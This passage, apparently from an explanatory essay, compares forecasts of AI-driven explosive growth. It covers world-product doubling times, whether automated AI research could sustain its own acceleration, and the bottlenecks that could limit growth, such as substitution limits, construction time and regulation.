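| Hanson, 1998 | World product | Machines do all jobs and computer prices halve every two years | 18 months |
| *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* | World product | All capital can multiply as fast as factory equipment | about a month |
| Coefficient Giving | World product | AI restores the loop between output and ideas | under 2.6 years, then falling |
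| Erdil and Besiroglu | World product | A digital worker costs $15,000 and people reinvest 20% of output | about 2.3 years |
| Forethought | Physical economy | Labour is free | about a year |
| Epoch AI | Robot production | Demand surges as it has in wartime | 5 to 16 months |

Others argue that growth could be much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set. They expect AI to direct human workers first, followed by machines that build copies of themselves and then atomically precise manufacturing. This last stage would use equipment quite unlike today's, so we can learn little about its speed from present factories.

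### Faster AI research

AI could also improve very quickly without a similar rise in world product. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, systems that fully automated AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without more computers. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% from better software alone, 65% from better chip technology alone, and 80% from greater chip production alone. None of these estimates of AI progress gives a doubling time for world product.

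*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the link to total output. In the model, discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. This is the most dramatic result in the literature considered here, but the simulation is simple. Like other models with unlimited acceleration, it gives a date at which the model breaks down rather than a lasting growth rate.

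Whether the feedback in AI research can already sustain itself is partly a matter of measurement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capabilities > 1

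They set the return to research at 1 because both research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and estimate the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. AI progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

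The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, and the product of the three quantities is a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high.

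The gap between 9% and 15% makes this result look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Using that estimate in their condition, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. On the other hand, a survey of technical workers found productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. The feedback is therefore probably too weak at present, but one cannot be confident of that without better data from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

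Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay narrow. AI could become very good at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making programs run faster, without becoming much better at the rest of the economy's work. The acceleration could also be brief. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can be made at most twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that having more researchers work side by side may do little to speed up research.

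### Bottlenecks and delays

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus studied whether cheap information can replace other goods and inputs. He points out that the cost of computing fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014 without speeding up overall economic growth. People cannot eat electronic output, and production also needs energy, materials and labour. If information is a poor substitute for these inputs, further improvements in computing eventually make almost no difference to total output.

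Nordhaus tested this on American spending in 89 categories of consumption between 1929 and 2012. When a product became relatively cheaper, people bought more of it, but its share of spending usually still fell. That is what one would expect if slow-moving sectors come to dominate the economy, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. This is good evidence that cheap computers alone do not produce explosive growth, but weaker evidence about machines that can do any job, because the data end in 2012 and the test concerns what people buy. Nordhaus holds that unlimited growth can come only from substitution in production.

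Even a few tasks left to humans could limit growth. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for 90% of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest is one half. An unlimited supply of machine work would then raise output at most tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, the limit would be a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings. The higher limit is nearly as much growth as in the whole farming era, so such bottlenecks could prevent endless growth and still allow something like a new growth mode.

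Some jobs may stay human because customers prefer people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas, who keep their jobs although machines can pour coffee. In Hanson's 1998 model, if jobs that only people can do kept a fifth of labour's original exponent, the doubling time would be 27 months instead of 18. A preference for human service would therefore slow growth in his model but not prevent a large acceleration.

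The same essay objects that the AK model works only if the exponent on capital is exactly one. If it is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually take over, and if it is higher, output becomes infinite in a finite time. This is a sound objection to forecasts of endless growth, but it matters less over a limited number of doublings. With an exponent of 0.95, capital would still be growing at three-quarters of its original rate after doubling eight times. With 0.77, the total in Hanson's 1998 model, it would be growing at a little over a quarter of that rate.

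Research also has diminishing returns. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, and companies kept chips improving on schedule only by spending far more on it. Thorstad argues against the claim that machine intelligence will improve itself explosively, which he distinguishes from weaker economic claims. His argument counts against any model that relies on faster research. It has little force against models in which factories build machines to supply labour, because copying existing machines requires no new ideas.

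Construction time is a more serious problem for monthly doubling. According to Epoch AI, building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, sometimes only six to nine, and two years or more in most Western countries. An economy that doubled every month would double six times during a six-month construction project, so to keep up, a factory would have to produce 64 times as much for its cost as one that opened immediately. At 30% growth a year, the same delay would require only about 15% more. Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that investment delays hardly matter is therefore reasonable for explosive growth as they define it, but it doesn't apply at Hanson's speeds. Machine workers could presumably build faster than people, but they would have to cut construction time from months to days.

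Regulation could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the better objections, but they think effective regulation would require lasting cooperation between countries that would all have strong reasons to defect. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance has already had some effect, leading developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

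### Are the models independent of the historical pattern?

Hanson's model-based and historical estimates have changed together. In 1998 he defended the model's 18-month doubling time partly by citing his own historical projection, which then had a median of one to two years. His historical forecast later fell to weeks or months, and modelling labour as something factories produce gave about a month. The AK model does not use the historical speed-up factors, but Hanson already knew what those factors implied when he argued that the model and the historical forecast agree. The agreement would be more convincing if someone had derived the one-month figure from production data alone, and Forethought's attempt at something similar gave a year.

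Hanson directs his warning that very few feedback loops ever change world growth at theories of an intelligence explosion. It also applies to his own loop, in which factories produce labour, though its advantage is that we can at least estimate how fast machines reproduce.

Davidson's 2021 argument uses the same long-run growth record as Hanson's, though not his eras or ratios, so doubts about early population figures affect both. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with digital workers and the input-output estimate depend instead on present costs and investment rates, which makes them more independent checks. Both support much faster growth, but not as fast as Hanson forecasts. Starting from a 15-year doubling time, they imply that growth would speed up by factors of roughly 7 and 15, compared with about 60 in the transition to industry and 250 in the transition to farming.
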